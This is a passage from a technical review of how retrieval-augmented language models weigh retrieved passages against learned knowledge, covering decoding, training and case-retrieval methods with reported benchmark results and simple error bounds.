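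| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8 | 87.6 | 41.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 |

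A correct document raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 20 points, and an incorrect one lowered it by 13. Given only the incorrect document and a prompt to answer from it, the model still answered correctly in almost two-thirds of cases. GPT-5.5 was far less resistant to single invented sentences. The documents averaged more than 2,300 words, and many of the incorrect ones may have been hedged or unconvincing.

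The right answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a model that always answered "no" would have nearly matched GPT-4o's score without documents. Medical training had mixed effects on resistance to incorrect documents. Meditron3-8B resisted them much better than the Llama model it came from, but the Qwen-based Meditron resisted them worse than the Qwen model it came from.

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested much more extreme errors. The researchers took 203 questions about clinical trial findings and replaced the treatment, in both the questions and the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models then read reports that seemed to show benefits from treatments such as bowling balls or heroin. The models could answer "uncertain", and did so more often without the reports. With the reports, they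 mostly reached the same conclusions as for the real treatments.

Instructing the models to be sceptical helped only a little. With that instruction, replacing the treatment raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Larger models were no more sensitive to the replacement, nor was a model fine-tuned on medical text. Some responses identified a problem but explained it away, including one that suggested a SIM card might be a flat, possibly absorbable material.

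These results seem to conflict with *ClashEval*, in which models were less likely to adopt absurd values. In the olanzapine case, GPT-4o could use a dose it had learned, but a model has no learned result for a trial of bowling balls. The question also asked what the given studies showed, so a literal answer could be an accurate report of false evidence. The more serious failure was that the models gave these answers without a warning. A system that answers the dose question with "300 mg, according to the leaflet" also gives no warning, even though its citation is accurate.

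### Weak memory in specialised fields

A model with little knowledge of a subject should be as easy to mislead as it is to correct. For example, it will repeat the dose given in a faulty drug leaflet as readily as one from an accurate leaflet.

Most of the evidence that models follow a document more often when they are less confident comes from general knowledge. Jeripity Venkata compared obscure facts with well-known ones, but most were about subjects such as films and books. *ClashEval* provides more direct evidence, since it found the same link in questions about drugs. Zhang and colleagues did not sort their health questions by how well each model knew the answer. Applying the pattern to a plant's procedures or a local court's rules is therefore an inference, based on comparisons of obscure and well-known facts and on one set of drug questions.

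Models may also be less likely to reject implausible values in these fields. A model can recognise 300 mg as an absurd dose only if it has learned roughly how large doses of that drug usually are. If a manual gives the tightening torque for a company's own valve as 300 newton-metres instead of 30, the model may have learned nothing that contradicts the error.

A model can still know some parts of a specialised field well. It may know a national guideline but not a hospital's stricter dose limit for elderly patients. If the retrieved protocol correctly sets that limit at 15 mg, the model's knowledge of the usual 30 mg limit could interfere with its use of the protocol, as learned knowledge did in Sun and colleagues' passage-only tasks. Local exceptions to familiar rules therefore need separate test questions.

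Developers can measure both risks on their own material by changing values in copies of a few dozen documents, some by half and some tenfold, and counting how often the model repeats the altered value. If the model nearly always repeats it, its answers on that subject can be no more reliable than the documents, and checking the documents will probably help more than a prompt telling the model to be sceptical of them.

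## How the network weighs passage against memory, and methods that change the balance

When a leaflet gives a maximum dose of 300 mg but a model learned 30 mg, the network scores each figure rather than looking both up and comparing them. Some parts of the network raise the score for 300 mg, others raise the score for 30 mg, and the model usually outputs the figure with the higher score. Researchers have looked for these parts and built methods that shift the scores towards the passage or towards memory. This has proved fairly easy, but it is much harder to make the shift favour the correct answer.

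### How the two answers compete

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model keeps a vector for every token in the prompt, and each layer adds something to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a head can copy "300" from the leaflet to the end of the prompt. A feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately, so it cannot copy from the leaflet. Its weights hold much of what the model learned in training, so when the vector represents this drug's maximum dose, the layer may add something that favours "30".

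After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token it can output. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. If copying adds 4 to the logit of 300 mg, memory adds 3 to the logit of 30 mg, and their logits are otherwise equal, 300 mg gets 73% of the probability that the two share. Real networks are more complicated, because later layers also process what earlier ones added.

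Some evidence for this account comes from switching components off. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) identified "memory heads", which recall learned facts, and "context heads", which draw facts from the prompt. Removing heads of one kind shifted the models' answers towards the other source. *ReDeEP* (2024), a method for detecting hallucinations in RAG, links these errors to feed-forward layers that add too much learned knowledge and copying heads that carry over too little of the passage.

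Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that influential attention heads often support both the remembered answer and the passage's answer, so removing a head can weaken both. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, point to two more difficulties in earlier work. The neurons identified as storing a fact vary with the search method and even with the question, and the place that stores a fact is not necessarily the best place to intervene.

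SPARK therefore leaves the choice to training. It adds a small gate to every feed-forward layer. The gate multiplies the layer's output by a number between 0 and 2, calculated from the current vector. Every gate starts at 1, so the model initially behaves as it did without the gates. Training changes only the gates and rewards answers that match a reference answer and follow the required format.

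The SPARK team also compared neuron activity in conflicts where only memory was right with those where only the passage was right. In a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 61.7% of neurons in the late feed-forward layers responded differently to the two cases, compared with 0.8% in the early layers. The trained gates had moved furthest from 1 in the layers with the most such neurons. This suggests that the network responds to the conflict mainly in its later layers, but a correlation can't show that those neurons determine the answer.

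On six reading-comprehension sets, SPARK raised the smaller model's average score from 56.0 to 67.0, but it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average only from 75.1 to 75.9. Some of the smaller model's improvement had little to do with conflicts. On three of the sets, ordinary RAG scored 59.9 and SPARK scored 69.1, but a version of SPARK that rewarded only correct formatting still scored 65.2. The passages in these sets contain the answers, so the scores mostly reflect how well a model follows the passage.

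### Comparing answers with and without the passages

Developers who use a commercial model usually can't change its layers, but they can compare its answers with and without the retrieved passages. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPT-4o-mini, using a further prompt to compare the two answers. If they differ, the system relies on the passages. On a sample of 100 questions, this check was right 81% of the time. It found 77% of the real conflicts, and 84% of the conflicts it reported were real.

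The comparison cannot correct an answer, because ConflictRAG always keeps the open-book answer when the two disagree. If the leaflet misprints 30 mg as 300 mg, ConflictRAG still answers 300 mg. The comparison can provide a warning, which a hospital or an engineering firm could use to send the question to a person. It requires two extra calls to the model for each question.

Most of ConflictRAG deals with retrieved passages that contradict each other, such as a 2010 guideline recommending 400 IU of vitamin D and a 2020 one recommending 600–800. A small classifier checks the embeddings of each pair of passages (ten pairs for five passages) and sends the uncertain ones, about a quarter of the pairs, to the language model. When dates explain the contradiction, the system prefers the newest source, and when the passages express opinions, it presents each view.

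When sources contradict each other on facts, the language model scores each one on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and agreement with the other sources. The criteria on which the sources differ most get the most weight. On 200 factual conflicts, the resulting choices matched human judgement 82.7% of the time, only about four points more than the 78.3% achieved by simply asking the model to pick a source. A high score also doesn't establish that a source is correct, since even the newest edition from the most authoritative publisher can contain a misprint.

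On ConflictQA, a set of questions in which passages conflict with what models learned, ConflictRAG answered 68.9% correctly, compared with 49.2% for ordinary RAG and 63.1% for a single prompt telling the model to find and resolve conflicts. GPT-4o graded the answers, and part of the lead came from presentation, since scores fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points when Wang and colleagues removed the notes about conflicts from the answers. They had also trained the classifier on other ConflictQA questions, although it worked nearly as well on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions.

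### Changing the probabilities during generation

Other methods intervene each time the model picks a token. Context-aware decoding, from *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2024), runs the model with and without the passage and combines the two sets of logits:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with passage − α × logit without passage

The setting α controls the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the leaflet makes 300 mg more likely, but not by enough to overcome the learned dose. With α = 1, the calculation is as follows:

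| Answer | Logit without passage | Logit with passage | Adjusted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg | 4 | 3 | 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 |
| 300 mg | 1 | 2.5 | 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4 |

If these are the only two candidates, ordinary generation gives 30 mg a probability of 62% and 300 mg a probability of 38%. The adjustment raises the probability of 300 mg to 88%. The formula strengthens whatever the passage made more likely. This is useful if the model's memory is out of date but dangerous if the leaflet contains an error, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

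Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, developed CK-PLUG, which can shift the balance either way and does so only at some tokens. It measures the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The entropy is 0 bits if one token has all the probability, and 1 bit if two tokens have half each. CK-PLUG calculates it with and without the passage. If the passage makes the model less certain, CK-PLUG treats the token as a sign of conflict. Otherwise it leaves the probabilities alone. At a conflict, it gives each of the leading candidates the score

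α · log p₀ + (1 − α) · log(p₁ / p₀)

where p₀ is the token's probability without the passage and p₁ its probability with it. Softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. The expression equals (1 − α) · log p₁ + (2α − 1) · log p₀, which makes the effect of α easier to see. At α = 1 only memory counts. At 0.5 the candidates keep the order they had with the passage. Below 0.5 the formula subtracts memory, much as context-aware decoding does.

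Changing α gives a wide range of control. Bi and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, replacing the answers in the passages. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the memorisation ratio was 43.5% without CK-PLUG, 9.9% at α = 0 and 71.9% at α = 1. Restricting the adjustment to conflicts was essential. At α = 0, Llama 2 gave either the original or the replacement answer 74.8% of the time with the restriction, but only 30.7% when the team adjusted every token.

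Someone still has to choose α. A developer who has checked the collection can set it low, but then the information about which source is right comes from the developer. CK-PLUG also has an automatic mode, which sets

α = H₁ / (H₀ + H₁)

where H₀ is the entropy without the passage and H₁ the entropy with it. CK-PLUG acts only when H₁ is larger than H₀, so the automatic α is always above 0.5. In other words, this mode can only lean towards memory.

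Suppose a more convincing leaflet for the same drug raises the probability of 300 mg to 60%, where the model without the leaflet gave 30 mg a probability of 95%. The entropy rises from 0.28 to 0.97 bits, α is 0.78, and 30 mg returns to the top with 83%. CK-PLUG therefore favours 30 mg whether the leaflet's dose is a misprint or a correction.

Suppose the model learned nothing about the drug and splits its probability evenly between the two doses. A misprinted leaflet raises the probability of 300 mg to 99%, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.08. Because the passage made the model more certain, CK-PLUG detects no conflict and leaves the error uncorrected. This second case is typical for rare facts.

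The automatic mode brought small gains on most of six tasks when the passages came from an ordinary search of Wikipedia. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 46.5% on Natural Questions and from 43.1% to 46.7% on HotpotQA, but fell from 86.4% to 86.1% on a fact-checking task.

Liu, Shang and Zhang, in *TruthfulRAG*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same signal. Their system uses a language model to break the retrieved text into short facts, each consisting of two things and the relation between them. It joins these facts into a graph, collects chains of up to two links starting from the items in the question, and keeps the most relevant. It then measures how uncertain the model's answer is with and without each chain. Chains that raise uncertainty beyond a threshold go into the final prompt, because the designers treat the extra uncertainty as a sign that the chain corrects a mistaken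 memory.

If a leaflet makes the model less certain about a dose, CK-PLUG's automatic mode shifts the answer towards the dose the model learned in training, while TruthfulRAG gives the model the leaflet's dose again. A rise in uncertainty shows that the leaflet and the model's memory conflict, but not which one is wrong.

Across four question sets, TruthfulRAG with GPT-4o-mini averaged 78.8%, compared with 68.6% for ordinary RAG. The best competing method, which has the model examine the differences between its own knowledge and the passage, averaged 76.5%. One of the four sets, FaithEval, tests whether models follow a passage even when it contradicts the facts. A method that always favours the passage has an advantage on this test, so a high score doesn't show that its answers are true.

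### Adding signals to the prompt

Another method, TCR, measures the conflict separately and passes the measurements to the model. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Seeing through the Conflict*. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated statements for each. Then they trained two embedding models on these statements. The first places a statement close to both its paraphrases and its contradictions, because all are about the same thing. The second places it close to its paraphrases but far from its contradictions.

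TCR uses the two embedding models to score how similar the question and the passage are in topic and in factual content. A third score estimates whether the language model can answer the question from memory. A small network turns the three scores into vectors. TCR places these at the start of the prompt, along with 20 trained vectors that act as an instruction, and leaves the language model unchanged.

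None of the three scores directly compares 30 mg with 300 mg. The factual score has a conceptual problem because it compares the passage with the question, and "What is the maximum dose?" states no dose that a leaflet could contradict. The third score reflects the model's knowledge, but only as the likelihood that the model can answer, not as the answer itself.

The headline result is also hard to accept because it does not match the results table. According to the abstract by Ye and colleagues, misleading passages override correct knowledge 29.3 percentage points less often with TCR. In the table, this measure is labelled "lower is better", yet Llama 3's figure rises from 19.5 with ordinary prompting to 61.9 with TCR. The label may be the wrong way round, because the paper elsewhere describes a fall in this measure as harmful. Even if it is, the improvement would be 42.4 points for this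 model and between about 37 and 43 for the other combinations of model and dataset, so no difference is close to 29.3.

TCR's other results are more consistent. When irrelevant text made up 30% of the retrieved material, accuracy fell by 7.2 points with TCR and by 18.4 with ordinary prompting. Without training on either field, TCR scored 55.8 on biomedical questions and 52.7 on financial ones, compared with 46.7 and 44.1 for ordinary prompting. TCR is one of the few methods here with any result from a specialised field, but the scores do not separate questions with false passages from the rest.

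### Training the model to choose

A developer with access to the weights can train the model on examples with good and bad passages. The reference answers show whether the passage or the model's memory was right in each example. The developer hopes the model will learn cues for choosing between them that still work when no reference answer exists.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every open-book answer repeats the misprinted 300 mg, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question.

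The Knowledgeable-R1 method also has the model write closed-book answers. It scores these together with the open-book ones, as if the model had written them all with the leaflet in the prompt. If the closed-book answers give the correct 30 mg, they score above the average, and training makes 30 mg more likely even when the leaflet is present. In most training data, passages are right more often than memory, so training would gradually teach the model to ignore what it had learned. To prevent this, the method shrinks the penalty for wrong answers from memory, sometimes to a hundredth of its size.

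Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context* (not the CK-PLUG paper, which shares the title), instead train a model through debates, using a method called TRACE. The model in training proposes an answer, a stronger model criticises it, and a third model decides when to stop, after at most five rounds. The team labels each question by whether memory, the passage or both supported the right answer, and discards it if neither did. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones from the debate less likely. It also discourages the model from ending its answers too early, because earlier versions had produced fragments such as "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom".

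Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts*, argue that a single model receives contradictory lessons when it has to follow some passages and reject others. Their method, RAPS-DA, trains three copies of the model as teachers: one for correct or partly relevant passages, one for contradictory or irrelevant passages, and one for false passages. A fourth copy, the student, writes its own answers, and the teacher for that kind of passage corrects the student's probabilities token by token. Training gradually concentrates on the tokens where the teachers disagree most. Once trained, the student receives only the question and the passages, with no label for the kind of passage.

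The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for the same model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The columns for correct and false passages are averages over three parts of ConFiQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with true and altered passages. The last column covers questions from the Chinese pharmacist licensing exam, with largely irrelevant passages.

| Method | Correct passages | False passages | Contradictory passages | Pharmacist exam |
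|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 28.0 | 28.0 | 29.7 | 64.5 |
| Ordinary RAG | 68.8 | 10.9 | 59.5 | 62.2 |
| CK-PLUG | 70.0 | 9.2 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.8 | 22.6 | 68.5 | 66.6 |
| GRPO | 78.3 | 24.2 | 75.3 | 66.5 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2 | 36.9 | 76.3 | 67.6 |
| TRACE | 89.6 | 41.4 | 90.6 | 69.1 |
| RAPS-DA | 85.7 | 48.1 | 87.3 | 69.9 |

All three specialised methods beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin on false passages, and two of them also did much better on correct ones. CK-PLUG did slightly worse than ordinary RAG on false passages. A fluent false passage may make a model more certain, in which case CK-PLUG does nothing. The table contains less independent evidence than it seems to, because the later papers apparently reused Lin and colleagues' figures for the older methods. The figures are the same apart from rounding.

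In their abstract, Lin and colleagues report that Knowledgeable-R1 gains 22.89 points when passages are false. This is its average lead over GRPO on questions the original model had answered correctly without passages. Over all the questions with false passages, its lead was 12.7 points. They also report there that it loses nothing when passages are correct, but it scored about two points below GRPO on two of the three sets of correct passages.

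When given false passages, RAPS-DA answered 48.1% of the questions correctly, while the original model answered 28.0% of them correctly without any passages. Falling back on what the original model could state can't alone explain the higher score. Similarly, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 22.6% of one group of multi-step questions correctly when both the passage and the original model's answer without passages were wrong.

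Several explanations are possible. Training on similar questions may have taught the model some of the answers, or how to word them for an exact match. In some multi-step questions, only one step of the evidence was false, so the rest of the passage could still help. TRACE's results support the point about wording. Removing the rule against stopping early lowered its average score by 4.1 points, compared with 2.8 for removing the debates.

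Testing on unfamiliar material better shows what the models learned about choosing between sources. Wang, Huang and colleagues ran most of these methods on ConflictQA, which they had not used in training. Ordinary RAG scored 34.3%, Knowledgeable-R1 36.5%, supervised fine-tuning 39.7% and RAPS-DA 42.7%. RAPS-DA's gain over ordinary RAG was 8.4 points, compared with 37.2 points on the false passages in ConFiQA. The tests differ because ConflictQA mixes supporting and false evidence, but much of the skill seems specific to the style of question or falsehood used in training. A hospital or a power station would have to create its own false passages for training, and the real errors in its documents might look different.

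### Confidence and rare facts

No method can reliably choose between the passage and the model's memory if a misprint looks the same as a genuine correction. The model has the same weights and the same input in both cases, so it will give the same answer. It can do better than chance only if errors show some sign, such as an impossible value or an implausible source, or if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

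Without such clues, the best policy depends on how reliable the two sources are on average. Let r be the share of questions for which the passage is right, and m the share for which the model is right closed-book. If their errors are independent, then among the conflicts where exactly one of them is right, the passage is right in a share of

r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + m(1 − r)]

This is above one half whenever r is greater than m. Suppose the passages are right 95% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, as it might be on well-known facts, the passage is right in 68% of these conflicts, and a good method for spotting when the model is right instead could correct many answers. If the model is right only 10% of the time, the passage is right in 99.4% of them. Always following the passage then causes very few errors, and a method that sometimes prefers memory has to be extremely selective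 to avoid adding more errors than it corrects.

The model's memory and the retrieved passage can share an error, since the model may have trained on the same outdated edition that is still in the collection. The two sources then agree, and none of these methods detects a problem.

CK-PLUG's automatic mode and TCR both rely on the model's confidence. With TCR, models gave up their own answer in about 42% of cases when the estimated chance of answering from memory was below 0.3, and in 4% when it was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues suggest trusting memory above 0.7 and examining the passage otherwise. This rule is safe only if high scores go with correct answers on the subject in question. In Chen, Hua and Xiao's tests of abstention, confidence signals were barely better than chance on events that a small model could not have learned about.

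The experiments on these methods provide little evidence about whether confidence works better for rare technical facts, because most used trivia or questions based on Wikipedia. The pharmacist exam is a professional test, but the model already answered 64.5% of it without passages, and the passages were irrelevant rather than false.

Methods that favour memory may be riskiest when the retrieved text gives a local exception to a familiar rule, such as a hospital's 15 mg limit for elderly patients. If the hospital's protocol makes the model less certain, CK-PLUG's automatic mode will shift the answer back towards the usual 30 mg. Developers who want protection against false passages should therefore count how many correct local rules the method overrides for every error it catches.

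## Using a few dozen examples: training on passages and retrieving solved cases

Training a model to handle false passages requires examples with known answers, and a specialised project may have only a few dozen. Developers can have a model write training questions from the documents and keep the few dozen real ones for testing. Or, if the known answers are measurements, they can retrieve the most similar measured cases and show the model those instead of explanatory text.

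### Training a model to read a domain's passages

In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary fine-tuning to preparing for an open-book exam without opening the book. Their method, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, adds passages to the training examples. A full example has a question, the passage with the answer, four distractors (passages that don't help) and a worked answer that quotes the relevant text. For a question about one pump's pressure limit, the distractors might give the limits of other pumps. The team left the right passage out of some examples so that the model had to memorise the answer. The best proportion of examples containing the right passage ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the question set.

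The table shows the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical research. In the last three sets, the model uses the documentation of software libraries to write commands for them.

| Method | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with passages | 58.80 | 0.03 | 26.43 | 8.60 | 43.06 |
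| Ordinary fine-tuning, no passages | 59.70 | 6.38 | 61.06 | 84.94 | 86.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with passages | 71.60 | 4.41 | 42.59 | 82.80 | 60.29 |
| RAFT, with passages | 73.30 | 35.28 | 74.00 | 84.95 | 86.86 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, adding passages lowered the score on four of the five datasets. RAFT avoided this drop, but on Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub it scored barely higher than ordinary fine-tuning without passages. The tests used the same documents as the training, so higher scores could come from better reading of the passages or better memory of the documents. The original model scored near zero on HotpotQA mostly because of the form of its answers. GPT-3.5 scored 41.5 on HotpotQA with passages and no extra training.

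A model can also overfit to the style of its training material. When the RAFT team removed the reasoning from the worked answers, the HotpotQA score fell to 25.62, which they attribute to overfitting to short answers. Training on a small collection written to one template carries a similar risk. *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAFT-style training on 1,040 chunks, 300 of them from general documents to help the model generalise. Developers can check for overfitting by testing on a manual from another manufacturer.

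### Sorting failures before training

In *TriageRAG*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) had a model write its own training questions from an unlabelled collection. The model picks a short answer from a passage, writes a question for it, and keeps the pair only if it can recover the answer from the passage. In computer science, 5,089 passages produced 20,669 usable questions.

The model then answers each question four times closed-book and four times with five retrieved passages. In this table, "right" means at least three correct answers out of four.

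| Category | Closed-book | Evidence in the passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Right | Yes or no | Right or wrong |
| Solved | Wrong | Yes | Right |
| Context failure | Wrong | Yes | Wrong |
| Retrieval failure | Wrong | No | Right or wrong |

A question counts as a context failure if the page with the pump's limit is in the prompt but the model still gets the limit wrong. The model then trains on the same prompt with the right answer. If the search missed the page, the question counts as a retrieval failure. The model still trains on the unhelpful passages with the right answer, so it learns to rely on its memory when the search fails. Varshney and Yadav wanted 60% of the training questions to be context failures and 20% to be retrieval failures, but context failures were too rare, so they made up the difference with solved questions.

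They compared the method with SimRAG (Xu and colleagues, 2025), which trains only on questions whose source passage the search finds. The table shows average accuracy for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. All the questions were multiple-choice, yes-or-no or similar.

| Method | Medicine | Science | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 52.3% | 87.4% | 68.0% |
| Ordinary RAG | 61.6% | 85.3% | 63.6% |
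| SimRAG | 63.7% | 85.7% | 61.8% |
| RAFT-style training | 64.1% | not reported | 67.3% |
| Random selection of questions | 64.1% | 87.5% | 67.6% |
| TriageRAG | 64.8% | 87.6% | 68.2% |

Most of TriageRAG's lead over SimRAG comes from the examples whose passages lack the answer. When Varshney and Yadav added the right passage to those examples, accuracy fell to 61.9% in computer science and 84.3% in science. A model trained only on passages that contain the answer apparently learns to rely on whatever the search returns. Random selection, which includes some unhelpful passages by chance, came within a point of TriageRAG in every domain. The sorting made a clearer difference with an 8-billion-parameter model, adding 2.3 points in computer science.

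In science and computer science, all this training only restored the accuracy the model had without passages, so switching retrieval off would have worked about as well on these tests. In medicine, a first round of training on general reading tasks had already raised accuracy to 64.0%, so TriageRAG itself added 0.9 points.

Training the retriever on its failures made results worse. In medicine, it found the source passage for 34% of generated questions, down from 48%, and accuracy fell to 59.1%. Many of the questions were not specific to one passage, so the retriever learned from misleading pairs.

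TriageRAG also teaches the model to answer when the evidence is missing, so it does not suit a system that has to cite its sources. Developers of such a system could train the model to decline instead, although Joren and colleagues' Mistral model declined less often after similar training.

### Retrieving solved cases

Suppose an engineer wants to predict the tensile strength of a new aluminium alloy before making it. A textbook passage may explain how zinc and magnesium strengthen the metal, but it won't give the strength of this alloy. A system that retrieves solved cases searches records of tested alloys for those with the most similar composition and heat treatment. It puts them in the prompt with their measured strengths and asks the model for the new alloy's strength. If one alloy with 5.6% zinc reached 570 megapascals and a similar one with 6.4% reached 600, the model might predict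 585 for an alloy with 6.0%.

Lookman, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Materials Informatics*, tested language models on a set of 831 aluminium alloys. With all the training records in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's predictions had an R² of 0.839, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. They also report that retrieving less than 10% of the training data worked about as well as using all of it. In one example, 2% of the data gave an R² above 0.9. They cite an unpublished study for this retrieval result and give few details.

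Lookman and colleagues present retrieval as a remedy for scarce data, but this result does not show that a laboratory needs only a tenth of the measurements. Retrieval shortens the prompt by choosing the most similar records for each new alloy, but someone must already have measured all the alloys in the set it chooses from.

Predictions can also change from run to run. With identical prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same prediction three times for only 34 of 136 steels, compared with 122 for the less accurate Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaging several runs reduces this variation.

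A laboratory adds to its collection of solved cases each time it tests a prediction. *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) describes MatRecall, a system that stores each prediction with its evidence, the true result and the error. Zhang and Tsuda tested it on 942 cases from 22 tasks, revealing each result only after the system had made its prediction. The table gives average errors for five tasks. The "fixed library" system retrieved only from the original training records, and the specialised models were separate programs for each task.

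| Property | No cases | Fixed library | MatRecall | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy of a crystal | 0.527 | 0.231 | 0.196 | 0.026 |
| Bulk modulus (GPa) | 42.0 | 18.0 | 22.4 | 15.8 |
| Nanocrystal size (nm) | 1.72 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Heating temperature in synthesis (°C) | 229 | 195 | 162 | 168 |
| Length of a laser melt pool (µm) | 672 | 278 | 92 | 174 |

MatRecall's median improvement was 61.7% over the model without cases and 14.5% over the fixed library. MatRecall was just 4.5% better than a system that stored only each question and its result. A laboratory could therefore get most of the benefit from a well-kept table of results.

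MatRecall beat the specialised models on 11 of the 22 tasks, mostly in synthesis and manufacturing. However, it could use the results of earlier test cases, while the specialised models received no updates. Each task also had at most 48 cases, so some of the differences amount to one or two predictions.

### How many cases to retrieve

Each extra case gives the model more evidence, but cases further down the ranking are less similar to the new one and may mislead it. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, analysed this trade-off mathematically. They assume that each outcome, such as an alloy's strength, is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise. The prompt contains m ordinary examples with noise variance σ² and n retrieved examples with noise variance σ²_rag. The ordinary examples are a random sample, while the retrieved ones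 lie close to the new case. A single, simplified attention layer makes the prediction, using weights it learned from random examples only. Leaving out constant factors, the bound on the expected squared error is

σ² + [d·m·σ² + d²·n·σ²_rag] / (m + n)² + B·[d/m + d²·(n / (m + n))²]

where B is the sum of the squares of the true weights.

The first term is the noise in the new measurement, which no method can remove. The second comes from noise in the examples and eventually shrinks as n grows. The third is bias, a systematic error that grows with the share of retrieved examples. With 4 inputs and 100 ordinary examples, the bracket in this term is 0.04 without retrieval, 0.17 with 10 retrieved examples and 0.89 with 30.

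The bias arises because the layer weights each example by how well it matches the new case, which produces predictions of the right size only if the examples are spread out. With four inputs of typical size, a retrieved copy of the new case contributes about four times the correct value to the average.

In this model, the best number of retrieved examples rises when the ordinary examples are noisier and falls when the retrieved examples are noisier. If lower-ranked retrieved examples are also noisier and more distant, the bound grows without limit as more are retrieved.

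Guo and colleagues also tested two older retrieval models on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Retrieving solved questions from the training set raised accuracy at first, but accuracy fell after about 20 examples on Natural Questions and 10 on TriviaQA. With Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose more slowly but kept rising as more were retrieved. The team attributes this to Wikipedia's much larger size, since it still contains relevant text after the training set has run out of similar questions. A set of a few dozen cases would run out of similar questions even sooner.

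*Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* (2024) reports a more favourable result for a layer trained on retrieved examples. If the retrieved examples follow the same rule as the new case, each is as useful as α²d + 1 random ones, where α is their minimum similarity to the new case and d is the number of inputs per example. With 20 inputs and α = 0.5, ten retrieved examples are as useful as 60 random ones.

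Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, build on Guo and colleagues' work but use the retrieved data for training. They assume that the trained model matches ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression. A retriever adds a dataset of n records to the m records the developer already has, and it picks the wrong dataset with probability δ. The expected squared error is then at least

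σ² + σ²·d / (m + n − d − 1) + δ·(n / (m + n))²·Δ²

where Δ is the distance between the true weights and those of the most similar wrong dataset. Suppose an engineer has 30 records of one machine, with 5 inputs each, and adds 270 retrieved records. The second term falls from 0.21σ² to 0.02σ². But if Δ² equals σ², the engineer would do better with the original 30 records alone once the retriever is wrong more than about 24% of the time.

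Lad and Hao then let the noise increase with rank. With records from the right dataset, the least-squares error due to noise still shrank in proportion to d/n, but a simple attention layer that averaged all the records uniformly became steadily worse. In simulations, giving unreliable records less weight solved the problem. The limit Guo and colleagues found may therefore come largely from how their layer combines examples.

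The stability of least squares also depends on the assumption in Lad and Hao's model that noisier records have more widely spread inputs, which makes those records more informative. If the noise grew quickly with rank but the spread didn't, least squares would deteriorate too. Modern language models are far more complex than either model, so developers can't use these formulas to decide how many cases to retrieve. As with passages, they have to test several numbers.

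### Leakage and missing baselines

Measured cases often come in families, such as alloys that differ only in heating time. If a system's collection contains a near-copy of the test alloy, the system can almost copy the answer. In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and Tsuda compared MatRecall with a retrieval system that could not store new results. MatRecall's median advantage was 4.1% when it had seen no earlier case from the same family and 20.2% when it had seen at least one. The larger figure is realistic for an engineer adjusting a known alloy, but not for one trying a new kind.

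Zhang and Tsuda also tested MatRecall on 429 further cases from material families that had not appeared in the earlier sequence, which is a fairer test of how it handles new materials. It still beat the fixed library on 9 of 14 tasks.

Language models may also have seen the test results in training. The measurements for the aluminium alloys came out in 2024, before the release of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, so some of the accurate predictions could come from memorised results.

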